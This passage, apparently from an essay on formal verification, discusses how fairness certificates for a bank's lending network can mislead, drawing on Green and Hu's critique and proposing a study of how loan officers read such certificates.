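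A failed proof can be especially informative when its assumptions are generous. If aircraft can nearly collide even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, pessimistic assumptions can't explain the result. A successful proof can also settle the cases everyone agrees on. The housing charity and the equal-pay group accept as similar any two applicants that the bank does. The bank's certificate covers all these pairs, so it is useful to all three even if they never agree about the others.

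The argument against imperfect proofs is that people may think they settle more than they do. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, argue that formal fairness criteria rest on unstated moral positions, and that procedural language makes disputed judgments seem certain and objective. The charity might find it harder to get a hearing once the bank could say that mathematicians had certified its network as fair. A more reliable verifier would make the bank's claim more impressive without improving its metric.

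Green and Hu also worry that people give too much weight to whatever they can measure. Judges are supposed to consider several goals in sentencing, including deterrence, rehabilitation and just punishment. Risk scores measure only the chance of reoffending, so they may lead judges to focus on keeping dangerous people in prison, even though nobody has publicly decided to change sentencing policy. Similarly, a bank's managers might check the worst score gap and stop asking whether the loans themselves are fair.

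Green and Hu offer no data on how people interpret certificates to support their argument, but the way specialists describe their own results provides some indirect evidence. Biswas and Rajan called networks "verified" even when their tool had found violations, and Christensen and colleagues use "correct" to mean agreement with a table. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) observes that studies of AI-written code typically measure verification only by the share of programs that a verifier accepts. It recommends separately measuring whether the specification matches what the user meant, since a program can pass with a specification that is true of any program.

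This evidence concerns how experts write. A regulator or loan applicant might be more sceptical or more easily impressed, but no published study appears to examine how such readers understand fairness certificates. Researchers could study this by giving loan officers one of two certificates for the same network. The first would say only "certified fair", while the second would state the metric and tolerances and include the pair that the charity considers unfair. If officers who saw the first certificate were much more likely to approve the network or dismiss the charity's complaint, that would support Green and Hu's concern.
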